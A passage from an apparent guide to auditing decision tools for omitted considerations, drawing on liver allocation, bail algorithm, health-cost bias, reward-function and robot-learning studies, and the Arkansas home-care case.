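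The score included cancer through separate versions of M1 and M2, with inputs for the number and size of tumours. The problem was mismeasurement, because the score included the right quantity but estimated it wrongly. The developers had fitted the cancer and non-cancer models to different groups of patients, and NHS Blood and Transplant found that the predictions also varied greatly with the baseline year, which was 2006 for one model and 2009 for the other.

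A single-change test exposes the fault, because switching a patient from "no cancer" to "cancer" lengthens the predicted survival. Narayanan and colleagues point out that reading the models' coefficients would probably not have revealed it, because each model looks reasonable by itself.

The remedies differ too. NHS Blood and Transplant refitted the models to more recent patients, changed the baseline years, and began using the new estimates in October 2022. It kept the five-year limit, so that gap remained.

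### What has happened to the score since

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked NHS Blood and Transplant to count years of life beyond the fifth, now that more data exist, and to include patients' quality of life while they wait. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties.

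A later statement from the charity PSC Support, *NLOS*, describes the review's draft recommendations. They include scoring patients by need, with measures of quality of life, and no longer using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would get a right of appeal and a tool for calculating their own priority. The review also acknowledged that few validated ways exist to measure quality of life for this purpose.

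Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete by December 2025 and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. In July 2026, Mehew and colleagues still described the score as part of the offering scheme. Implementation may take some time, since PSC Support complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

A score based on need would not count any years after a transplant. It would still leave out the later years of a young patient's life, but the omission would now be a stated choice that patients could dispute. Whether young patients would do better depends on how the new score measures need. Ranked on UKELD alone, the younger and older patients in the 2024 study would have placed about equally.

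### Deciding what each gap means

Somebody may have left a consideration out for a good reason, so an empty row in the gap table is not yet a finding against the tool. The auditor should look for a record of the decision, preferably one written before anyone complained, and ask whether the reason still holds.

Some facts should not influence a decision. If the law forbids a hospital to consider a patient's religion in timing his discharge, the discharge tool should give it no weight. But leaving a sensitive fact out of the inputs does not guarantee fair treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that a tool with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs, and that a tool with the right target may need to know a patient's race to predict that target well. The auditor should therefore ask a lawyer which uses of a fact the law forbids.

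Other facts are too easy to manipulate. That is usually a good reason to reject a particular measurement, but seldom a good reason to ignore the consideration behind it. If the discharge tool asked relatives whether they could cope, and "no" always kept the patient in hospital, some families would learn to answer "no" even when they could cope. The answer should therefore stay out of the score, but the daughter's burden is still real, and a nurse could assess it instead.

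The stated reason for omitting a consideration can also depend on which goals were chosen beforehand. The liver score ignores how long most patients have waited. The British Liver Trust says that, according to research, waiting time does not help meet any of the three goals the health service considered (need, making the most of each liver, and benefit). That is a sound reason if no other goal is relevant. A patient who objects after waiting three years may be appealing to a fourth goal, that people should take turns.

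Sometimes another part of the process handles a consideration that the tool omits. The bed manager may see emergency department waiting times on a different screen, so the tool does not need to show them. The auditor should check that this happens in practice, for instance by finding out, for 20 recent early discharges, who considered the point, whether they did so before the decision, and whether they could have changed the decision. A policy that requires staff to telephone carers is poor evidence that they do so if only three of the 20 carers received a call.

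If no document mentions the consideration and nobody can recall discussing it, the gap was probably unnoticed. The patient group raised the five-year cap in 2015, so that gap had been noticed. It was not clearly justified either, because a lack of data explains why the developers chose five years but not why later years should count for nothing. An auditor needs a separate label for a gap that people knew about and left open.

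| Consideration in allocating livers | Where the scheme deals with it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will die soon without a transplant | A separate list with first priority | Handled elsewhere |
| Time already spent waiting | Outside the score for most patients, though it decides the order for some rarer conditions | Deliberate, with a reason that depends on the goals |
| Quality of life while waiting | Absent from the score, but doctors can consider it for livers that centres allocate | Partly handled elsewhere |
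| Years of life after the fifth | Nowhere in the score | Known and left open |

These classifications can go out of date. PSC Support describes the livers that centres allocate as a lifeline for some of its patients, because doctors can use them to help people the score disadvantages. If those livers moved to a national ranking before the score changed, no part of the process would account for quality of life. The auditor should note beside each "handled elsewhere" which part of the process it relies on, and check the row again whenever that part changes.

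## Testing outcome data for a missing objective

The gap table shows that the discharge tool doesn't account for carers' hours, but not whether this matters. If the patients at the top of its list needed little help at home, the omission would do no harm. An auditor can find out by looking at what happened to past patients with the same score.

### Comparing cases with the same score

The auditor chooses an outcome from the panel's list that the tool does not predict, and groups past cases by the tool's score. Within each group, the auditor compares the average outcome for different kinds of case. If the averages differ between kinds of case with the same score, the score leaves out something about that outcome.

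Suppose the hospital telephones the families of 500 patients who went home early and asks how many hours of unpaid care they gave in the first fortnight. These are invented results:

| Predicted risk of return | Patient's home | Patients | Returned within 30 days | Average hours of unpaid care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6% | With another adult | 200 | 10 (5%) | 46 |
| 4–6% | Alone | 100 | 5 (5%) | 14 |
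| 9–11% | With another adult | 120 | 12 (10%) | 58 |
| 9–11% | Alone | 80 | 8 (10%) | 19 |

The tool predicts readmissions equally well for patients who live alone and patients who live with someone, so a conventional accuracy test would not reveal a problem. But in the lower band, patients who live with someone need 32 more hours of care from their families, and the tool treats the two groups as equally good candidates. If a readmission is as bad as 200 hours of care, 32 hours matter as much as 16 percentage points of risk, which is far more than the difference in risk between the bands.

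Chance is an unlikely explanation. If families' hours have a standard deviation of 30, groups of this size would typically differ by about 4 hours through luck alone.

The result depends on how the auditor divides the patients. If men and women in the lower band both average about 35 hours, an auditor who compares only the sexes will find no difference. The auditor should therefore try several divisions and check how widely the hours vary within each band.

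The same comparison can reveal considerations that the panel missed. An auditor who ran it on every outcome in the hospital's records might find that, at equal scores, patients who speak little English call an ambulance more often after going home. That would suggest a need for interpreters. But if the auditor tests 40 outcomes at the usual 5% significance threshold, about two would look significant by chance, so the auditor should check any unexpected difference against data from later patients.

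### Illness at equal scores in a US health algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th.

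The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and test results. The tool did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's total medical costs over a year.

The tool worked as a predictor of cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, which averaged $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. They had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

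Costs were equal but illness was not, because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, job and childcare demands that make appointments difficult, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

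Predicting costs more accurately would not have closed the gap, because the costs themselves differed. The fault is therefore that the target omits untreated illness, not that cost was mismeasured. The true gap may be even larger than the study found, because diagnoses depend partly on seeing a doctor and the Black patients had fewer outpatient visits.

The case for using cost was that the extra care was partly meant to save money and that cost was the standard target across the industry. The researchers found that doctors' review did little to correct the result. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, while the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

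### What the 46.5% figure measures

In the study's best-known result, a simulation that closed the gap in illness raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation kept cost as the target and did not retrain the tool.

The researchers swapped a White patient above the 97th-percentile cut-off for a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used patients' actual illnesses, which a working tool would have to predict. The researchers never brought in a White patient from below the cut-off, however ill.

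In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the target by training three new models on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
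| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share but left it well below 46.5%. (The cost model's 14.1% differs from the original 17.7% because the researchers built that model themselves.) All three models did reasonably well at finding patients with high costs and patients with many illnesses, so an auditor who checked only overall accuracy could have accepted any of them.

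The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had a combined 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### When a tool seems to outperform people

Outcome data can also reveal omitted payoff bias. Suppose doctors choose 100 patients for early discharge and seven are readmitted, while the tool chooses 100 and five are readmitted. The tool looks better on readmissions alone, but the families of its patients give an average of 45 hours of care each, compared with 20 hours for the doctors' patients. If a readmission counts as 200 hours, the average burden per patient is 34 hours for the doctors' choices (0.07 × 200 + 20) and 55 hours for the tool's (0.05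 × 200 + 45).

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to rule out this bias in a study of judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The researchers chose this decision because its aims are unusually narrow. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court.

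Sentencing would have been a much worse choice. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) point out in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that a sentence also depends on the defendant's circumstances, culpability and remorse, and on what society thinks the crime deserves. Even if a model predicted reoffending better than a judge, that would not show that the judge's sentences were wrong.

The bail study used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model on part of the data to predict failure to appear from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges had released 73.6% of defendants. The researchers estimated that releasing the same number, starting with those at lowest predicted risk, would have reduced failures to appear by 24.7%. Alternatively, they estimated that the city could have jailed about 42%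 fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Both figures assume that judges would always follow the model. The researchers found similar but smaller gains in felony cases from 40 large urban counties.

The judges may have had other aims that the model sacrificed. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for evidence of this in three ways.

### Checking for other aims

They first scored the model's choices on other crimes, to check whether judges had been accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence. With the release rate unchanged, the model that predicted only failure to appear would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. A model trained to predict those three crimes would have cut re-arrests for them by 57.3% and still led to fewer failures to appear than the judges' decisions did.

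Because the model did better on every type of crime in the records, it would look better whatever weight a judge gave to each. If the estimates are right, this rules out a trade-off between court attendance and those crimes. It doesn't rule out a trade-off with aims the records do not cover, such as keeping a parent at home with young children. Ludwig and Mullainathan wrote in 2021 that testing a tool against several objectives was not yet standard practice.

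The researchers next looked at the racial makeup of those jailed. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of those the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the model would have jailed. When the researchers stopped the model from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage over the judges. They could also reduce the minority share of those jailed below the judges' level and still have fewer failures to appear.

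The model's advantage therefore does not depend on jailing more people from minority groups. But matching the judges is a low standard of fairness. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) attributes two-thirds of the difference in release rates between White and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of the release decisions. A group total also doesn't show which individuals go to jail. The share of Black defendants could stay the same while the model jailed more people caring for a sick relative.

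The data did not include defendants' jobs or families, so to account for these the researchers turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia with 16 judges and 1,920 cases. Half of the judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions of whether a defendant would fail to appear or commit another offence. Kleinberg and colleagues reasoned that judges who were already making the best decisions for their own aims, including unmeasured ones, would not change their behaviour when they saw the guidelines.

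Judges with the guidelines agreed with the recommendations much more often than judges without them, releasing more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones. This is evidence against the idea that the judges had been predicting risk perfectly and balancing it against everything else they valued.

The result is weaker evidence that the judges had no other aims. A judge who cares about defendants' families and is also poor at predicting risk would have good reason to use better predictions. Some judges may also have followed the guidelines because they were official, or because a decision that followed them would be easier to defend if a released defendant committed a crime. In that case, the guidelines could have led judges to give up an aim they had previously pursued. With only eight judges in each group, the result could also depend on a few individuals.

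### A model of the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, without data on what defendants did after release. They then ranked defendants by their predicted likelihood of being released by the judges. If judges were making good use of information missing from the records, such as a defendant's manner in court, this model should have done worse than the judges.

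The model of the judges did better than the judges themselves. Judges in the second most lenient fifth had a jailing rate 6.6 percentage points higher than those in the most lenient fifth, and 9.9% fewer failures to appear. With the same increase in jailing, the model of the judges would have reduced failures to appear by 13.4%, and the model of risk by 20.1%. Models trained on a single judge's decisions also outperformed the actual judges, so the result does not come only from averaging many people's opinions.

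The researchers conclude that whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, added noise rather than useful information. That is reasonable for predicting failure to appear, but the comparison has the same weakness as before. If a judge released a high-risk defendant because the defendant was a sick child's only carer, the imitation would miss this reason and score better as a result.

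Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) tested this more directly in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, by checking whether any preferences of a certain kind could explain a judge's choices. Suppose a judge cares about the risk of failure to appear and is more lenient with young defendants. Among defendants of the same age, she should not jail people who are less likely to miss court than those she releases. The researchers tried several assumptions about what judges cared about, including race, age and whether the charge was a felony, and allowed for judges having information missing from the records. At least 20% of the 25 judges with the most cases made decisions that did not fit these assumptions, which the researchers interpret as systematic mistakes about risk.

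This test still has to assume some limit on what judges care about. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that without one, some set of preferences would explain whatever decisions judges made. In their example, the data did not record marriage, so if married defendants were more likely to miss court and judges were also more reluctant to jail them, a deliberate choice could look like a mistake. An auditor therefore can't establish from outcomes alone that people have no unmeasured aims, and should also ask them for their reasons.

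### Why outcome data can mislead

These studies all depend on having the right outcomes, which a hospital's records may not contain. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes five ways in which a recorded outcome can mislead the people who build or test a tool. In the paper's causal diagram, recorded and unrecorded facts about a case affect the human decision. That decision can then affect both the outcome people care about and the proxy the tool predicts.

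| Source of error | What goes wrong | In the discharge tool |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the outcome people care about | A patient who is ill at home but never returns counts as a success |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | A night nurse reduced the hours that a daughter had to work |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Nobody knows how a patient who stayed in hospital would have managed at home |
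| Selection bias | Facts about the case influenced past decisions, so the data over-represent some people | Doctors rarely sent patients home to frail husbands, so the data include few of them |
| Confounding | An unrecorded fact affected both the decision and the outcome | A nurse saw that a daughter was exhausted and delayed the discharge |

When the decision has no effect on the outcome, as when a tool estimates the nutrients in food, measurement error is the only one of the five problems that can arise. The discharge tool can have all five.

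The framework helps diagnose errors in measuring an aim that someone has already identified. Guerdan and colleagues recommend looking for a missing aim with a thought experiment called the Oracle Test. The auditor imagines that the tool predicts its target perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. A perfect discharge tool would predict that patient A will not return within 30 days, but his daughter would still have 60 hours of work.

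### Outcomes visible only for some cases

A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the bail researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. They initially assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This could be wrong if judges had good reasons to treat the two groups differently. In the researchers' example, judges can see which young defendants have gang tattoos, and they jail all of those who do. A model without that information would rate them as safe as the young defendants without tattoos whom the judges released.

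The researchers addressed this problem by comparing judges. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers knew whether each person released by the most lenient fifth of judges had come to court, and they used the model to choose more of these people to jail. On average, the stricter judges had a jailing rate 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient group's and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. The model could have reduced them by 32.9% with the same increase in jailing.

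A hospital could use its staff rota in the same way. Suppose one bed manager sends home 20 of every 100 patients early, and four of their carers report severe strain. Another manager, who works different days but sees similar patients, sends home 30 early, and nine carers report severe strain. The ten extra discharges account for five extra cases of strain. If the second manager would also have discharged the first manager's 20, this suggests that half of the patients whom only she would send home early have carers who will struggle. The auditor should check that the two managers see similar patients.

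Where there is no such natural experiment, the auditor can calculate bounds, the best and worst results that the missing data allow. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed, as an extreme case, that everyone the most lenient judges had jailed would have failed to appear. The model's estimated reduction in failures to appear, with the jailing rate unchanged, then fell from 24.7% to about 14%, or 58.3% of the original figure. Unobserved differences between defendants could therefore explain much, but not all, of the model's advantage.

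### Outcomes that the decision changed

The telephone survey in the first example has a different problem, because it counts care that patients would have needed even without early discharge. Suppose similar patients who stayed until their planned date needed an average of 30 hours from their families over the same fortnight if they lived with someone, and 10 hours if they lived alone. Early discharge then added 16 hours for the first group (46 minus 30) and 4 for the second. The difference between the groups shrinks from 32 hours to 12, which still matters as much as six percentage points of readmission risk.

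Past decisions can also hide an omission. If the hospital sent night nurses to the families struggling most, those families might report no more hours of care than anyone else. The auditor could conclude that the tool didn't need to consider carers, and the hospital might then cut the nursing that had kept their hours down. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a similar risk because the extra care might have improved the health of patients with high scores. They ran separate checks to rule out a large effect. An auditor of the discharge tool should record what help each family received and compare families who received the same help.

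### Outcomes that nobody recorded

If the hospital has no record of carers' hours, the auditor can measure them for a sample of families. With a standard deviation of 30 hours, about 14 families in each group would be enough to detect a true difference of 32 hours four times out of five, and about 100 in each group would be enough for a difference of 12 hours. The auditor should choose families at random within each score band, because volunteers may be unusually angry or have unusually light duties.

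Bounds can also help when some families don't answer. Suppose the auditor calls 100 families, 70 answer, and 28 of those report more than 40 hours of care a week. The share among all 100 must be between 28%, if none of the others gave that much care, and 58%, if all of them did. If the hospital had decided beforehand that anything over 25% was unacceptable, the auditor would not need to reach the other 30 families, but with a limit of 50% the auditor would have to keep calling.

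A second proxy may be cheaper than a survey. Guerdan and colleagues recommend testing a model that predicts one proxy against other recorded outcomes that experts also consider relevant. The hospital might count night-time calls to community nurses and families' requests for respite care among patients with the same score. If both are more common for patients who live with someone, the survey result becomes more credible. But both proxies can miss the same families, because those who do not know that these services exist will use neither, however exhausted they are.

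The auditor can also run a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how wrong a measurement would have to be to change the conclusion. In the survey's lower risk band, relatives who lived with the patient reported 46 hours and those who lived elsewhere reported 14. Exaggeration could explain this difference only if the first group exaggerated more than three times as much as the second. The finding is less secure once the auditor subtracts the care that would have been necessary anyway. If relatives who lived with early-discharged patients overstated their hours by about a third, and everyone else answered accurately, the true figure for those relatives would be about 34 hours. The extra burden would then be about 4 hours for both groups.

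## Using people's disagreement with the tool to detect a missing variable

Outcome data can expose an omission only if someone recorded the relevant outcome, but people who know the cases may have noticed the problem anyway. If a ward nurse refuses to send home the patient at the top of the discharge tool's list, she may have seen something that isn't in any record, such as the patient's daughter crying at the bedside. She may also be tired or wrong, so an auditor who wants to learn from her disagreement has to find out the reason for it.

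### Pairs of cases on which people agree

Most people find it hard to score a case out of 100 but easy to judge which of two cases is better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) used such judgements to check reward functions, the formulas that score a self-driving car's behaviour while its software learns. The paper described two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way, then calculated which drive each formula scored higher.

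Knox and colleagues compared how published reward functions score a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They collected 19 publications, studied ten in detail, and could calculate both scores for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

They also tested how much risk each function tolerated. Let *G* be the score for a whole drive and *p* the chance of arriving safely. The indifference point is the value of *p* at which setting off scores the same as staying parked:

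*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(arrives) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crashes)

Suppose a function gives 0 for staying parked, 100 for arriving and −900 for crashing. Then *p* is 0.9, because nine safe trips and one crash together score 0, the same as staying parked. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is a crash every 95 km. To raise that distance to 100,000 km, the designer would have to score a crash at about −1,000,000.

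Even the strictest of the nine functions would have scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by real-world standards. The functions come from research papers from 2017 to 2020, so the results show how easily designers make such errors, not how cars on the road behave today.

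A wrong order shows that the function is flawed but not why. The function may misweight crashes, by setting the penalty too low, rather than omit them. Knox and colleagues therefore have a separate check for missing attributes, in which the designer compares the function with a list of what matters in driving. Their list includes progress, collisions, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They treat a gap as a warning to investigate. For example, a function that rewards progress but omits the passengers' experience may produce a car that accelerates and brakes violently.

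Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in a later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list nine publications whose reward functions left out passenger comfort entirely. The simplest safety formula they describe, which a dozen publications used, penalizes a low-speed scrape as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They call for a framework for validating reward functions, which suggests that checks like Knox and colleagues' had not become routine.

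To distinguish a missing variable from a wrongly weighted one, an auditor can construct pairs of cases that match on every input the tool uses and differ only in the suspected consideration. For the discharge tool, both patients could be 79, have the same diagnosis and history, and live with another adult. One lives with a healthy daughter who has taken leave from work, and the other with a husband who has dementia. The tool has to give both patients the same risk because their inputs are identical. If nine out of ten nurses agree on which patient to send home first, no reweighting of the existing inputs could reproduce their choice.

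This test is conclusive about the tool's ranking, but the auditor must already suspect that the carer matters.

### Measuring how well a score explains people's choices

Real cases differ in many ways at once, and people are inconsistent. A method from robotics allows for both. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) describes software that infers what a person cares about from how they guide a robot arm by hand. The software considers a fixed list of features, such as keeping a cup close to the table or away from a laptop. Earlier methods looked for the combination of features that best fitted the person's movements. This method also estimates whether any combination fits well.

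Bobu and colleagues assume that people choose an option with a probability proportional to exp(β × score), where β measures how closely choices follow the score. People choose at random when β is zero and nearly always choose the highest-scoring option when it is very large. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the feature weights. If β is low for every possible set of weights, the listed features cannot explain people's choices, so a feature may be missing from the list.

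In one illustration, a simulated person perfectly demonstrated moving a cup while keeping it close to the table, and the estimated β was high. A real person's less exact version gave a moderately high β. The third demonstration was also perfect, but it kept the cup away from the person's body, an aim that was not on the list. The estimated β was at the bottom of the range, and the software could not identify the demonstration's purpose.

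The formula becomes simple when people choose between two cases whose scores are one point apart. Let *p* now be the share of choices that favour the higher-scoring case. Then:

*p* = exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), so β = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose an auditor gives ward nurses the full notes of 100 pairs of past patients whose predicted risks differ by one percentage point. Without seeing the tool's figures, the nurses choose which patient in each pair should go home early. These are invented results:

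| Pairs | Number | Nurses agree with the tool | Share | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 81 | 81% | 1.45 |
| Neither patient has a carer at home | 80 | 72 | 90% | 2.20 |
| At least one patient has a carer at home | 20 | 9 | 45% | −0.20 |

The rows after the first show that nearly all the agreement comes from patients without carers. Where a carer is involved, the tool's ranking predicts the nurses' choices no better than chance. β is negative there, but 9 out of 20 is too close to half to show that nurses prefer the patients whom the tool ranks lower. An auditor who saw only the first row might conclude that the tool works well and the nurses are slightly erratic.

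Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from about −1.1 to 0.7 for pairs with a carer, and from about 1.5 to 2.9 for pairs without one.

β can't be interpreted by itself because it depends on the units of the score. If the tool reported the same risks in half-points, every score difference would double and every β would halve, so auditors should compare groups on the same scale. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for a "low" β by running the method on a few simulated examples where the answer is known.

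A low β shows where the tool fails to explain people's choices, but the auditor still has to find the reason. In the example, the auditor would read the notes for the 11 disagreements. If in ten of them the nurses chose the patient whose relative had less care to provide, hours of care would be a strong candidate for the missing variable. The auditor should then check this on new pairs.

### Noise, habits and the wrong lessons

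Bobu and colleagues tested their method on people who pushed a moving robot arm to correct it. They estimated β for each push, varying which features the software included. The estimates were significantly higher when the software had a feature for whatever the person was trying to correct.

They then ran a study in which 12 people corrected the robot on four household tasks. One version of the software used β to set how much it learned from each push, while the other treated every push as a correction to a feature already on its list. When people corrected something outside the list, the version that used β came closer to what they wanted. When the feature was on the list, the two versions performed about equally well.

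If someone straightened a tilted cup and the weaker version of the software had no feature for tilt, it wrongly changed its weights on other features. A hospital could make the same mistake by retraining the discharge tool on staff overrides. Suppose nurses keep patients in the hospital when their relatives are exhausted, but the data have no field for exhaustion. The retrained model may learn to recommend keeping anyone who lives with another adult, including patients whose relatives are rested and eager to have them home.

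Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their method is that it can mistake a missing variable for slight noise. This is most likely with a flexible model, because some set of weights may fit almost any small set of choices. Only more data, covering more varied situations, can reduce the problem. For example, a discharge tool with hundreds of inputs might match the nurses' choices on one ward because postcodes or prescriptions there happen to correlate with family circumstances, and then fail on another ward.

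The method also can't distinguish a missing variable from a faulty model of how people choose. A nurse who always picks the patient on the left would produce a low β even if the tool left nothing out. The experiments covered only simple arm movements with a few features, so they don't show how well the method would work on medical decisions.

An auditor can partly separate noise from a missing variable by giving each pair to several nurses, who decide independently. In the example, nurses disagreed with the tool in 19% of pairs. If those disagreements were random slips, five nurses would all disagree with the tool on the same pair only about once in 4,000 pairs. Two or three such pairs among 100 would suggest that the nurses had a shared reason for disagreeing.

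A shared reason can still be a bad one. One discharge that went badly years ago may have convinced all five nurses that nobody should go home on a Friday. The auditor should ask the nurses for their reasons after they have chosen, and compare those reasons with the panel's list.

### Asking people to teach the missing variable

When a low β shows that a variable is missing, a person may be able to supply it directly. In Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues' *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), when β falls below a set threshold, the robot stops adjusting its weights and prompts the person to teach it the missing variable. To teach it about the laptop, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels safe. The researchers call this movement a feature trace.

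The person doesn't have to assign any numbers, because the software treats the feature as weakening steadily along the trace. A trace of 11 positions gives 55 comparisons of a stronger position with a weaker one, and a neural network learns the feature from these. The software adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the person's original correction to set the weight. This method needed much less human input than learning from demonstrations of the whole task, and it produced rewards that worked better in new situations.

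A ward could try something similar without a robot. The auditor could ask a nurse who overrode the tool to rank ten patients by how much each showed whatever had worried her. Her ranking would provide 45 pairwise comparisons. The auditor could then look for facts in the notes that follow the same order, or ask another nurse what the ranking seems to measure.

This approach assumes the person knows what she is correcting. Bobu and colleagues consider that reasonable for their robot, because the teaching starts only after someone has stepped in to fix a particular fault. It is a less safe assumption on a hospital ward, where a nurse may be able to say only that the discharge felt wrong.

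### How much an override proves

Hospitals and courts often already have records of overrides, so overrides take less work to study than constructed pairs, but they are much harder to interpret. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. They compared the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) under each judge with an estimate of what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants.

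On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had made those decisions at random. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm.

Counting overrides would therefore have been a poor way to find out what this algorithm lacked. Comparing the judges who beat it with those who didn't is more informative. In a survey, the judges who beat it attached far more importance than the others to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The others attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race.

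Angelova and colleagues also built models that imitated the judges using only the information available to the algorithm. The skilled judges outperformed their models, although in Kleinberg and colleagues' New York study a model of the judges did better than the judges themselves. A person who outperforms such a model probably knows something useful that is missing from the records. An auditor could use this comparison to choose whom to interview. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive.

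Some overrides had more to do with recent events than with the defendant. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, the less skilled judges became more likely to detain other defendants who looked low-risk. A bed manager might keep more patients in hospital the week after a discharged patient died at home. The auditor should check whether overrides cluster after such events before treating them as signs of a missing variable.

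These results are also difficult to apply to other tools because people override tools for different reasons. The skilled judges knew facts that helped to predict misconduct, so the algorithm was missing an input. A nurse who overrides the discharge tool to spare a daughter has a goal that the tool's target omits. If she sends patient B home instead of patient A, an evaluation based on readmissions alone will count her decision as an error, which is another case of omitted payoff bias.

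Angelova and colleagues can defend using misconduct as their standard because the law in their setting requires judges to consider only misconduct. They also got similar results with several definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted different kinds by their social cost. No such law limits what ward staff may consider when they discharge a patient, so an auditor should compare overridden and accepted recommendations on every outcome from the panel's list that the hospital can measure.

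A lack of overrides is weak evidence that no variable is missing. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that this happens because recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions. A bed manager may likewise follow the list because she would have to justify departing from it. This is why the nurses in the earlier example chose before seeing the tool's figures.

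### Complaints about home care in Arkansas

When staff have no power to override a tool, the people it affects may be the only ones who can object. This happened in Arkansas, where a state programme pays for carers to help disabled and elderly people at home. For about 17 years, nurses decided how many hours of care each person needed. In January 2016, the state began using an algorithm instead.

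*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017) describes a new system in which a nurse asked 286 questions and an algorithm used the answers to place the person in one of 23 tiers, with allocations from 6 to 81 hours of care a week. Nurses could not move anyone to a different tier. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with all daily activities, went from 56 hours a week to 32. According to the plaintiffs, by May 2016 the change had cut hours for 47% of beneficiaries and raised them for 43%.

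*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how the faults were discovered. Ledgerwood and an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs sued in federal court in 2016, represented by Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas. In court, De Liban asked Brant Fries, who leads the organisation that designed the algorithm, to work out Jacobs's category from her assessment. Fries did so, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation.

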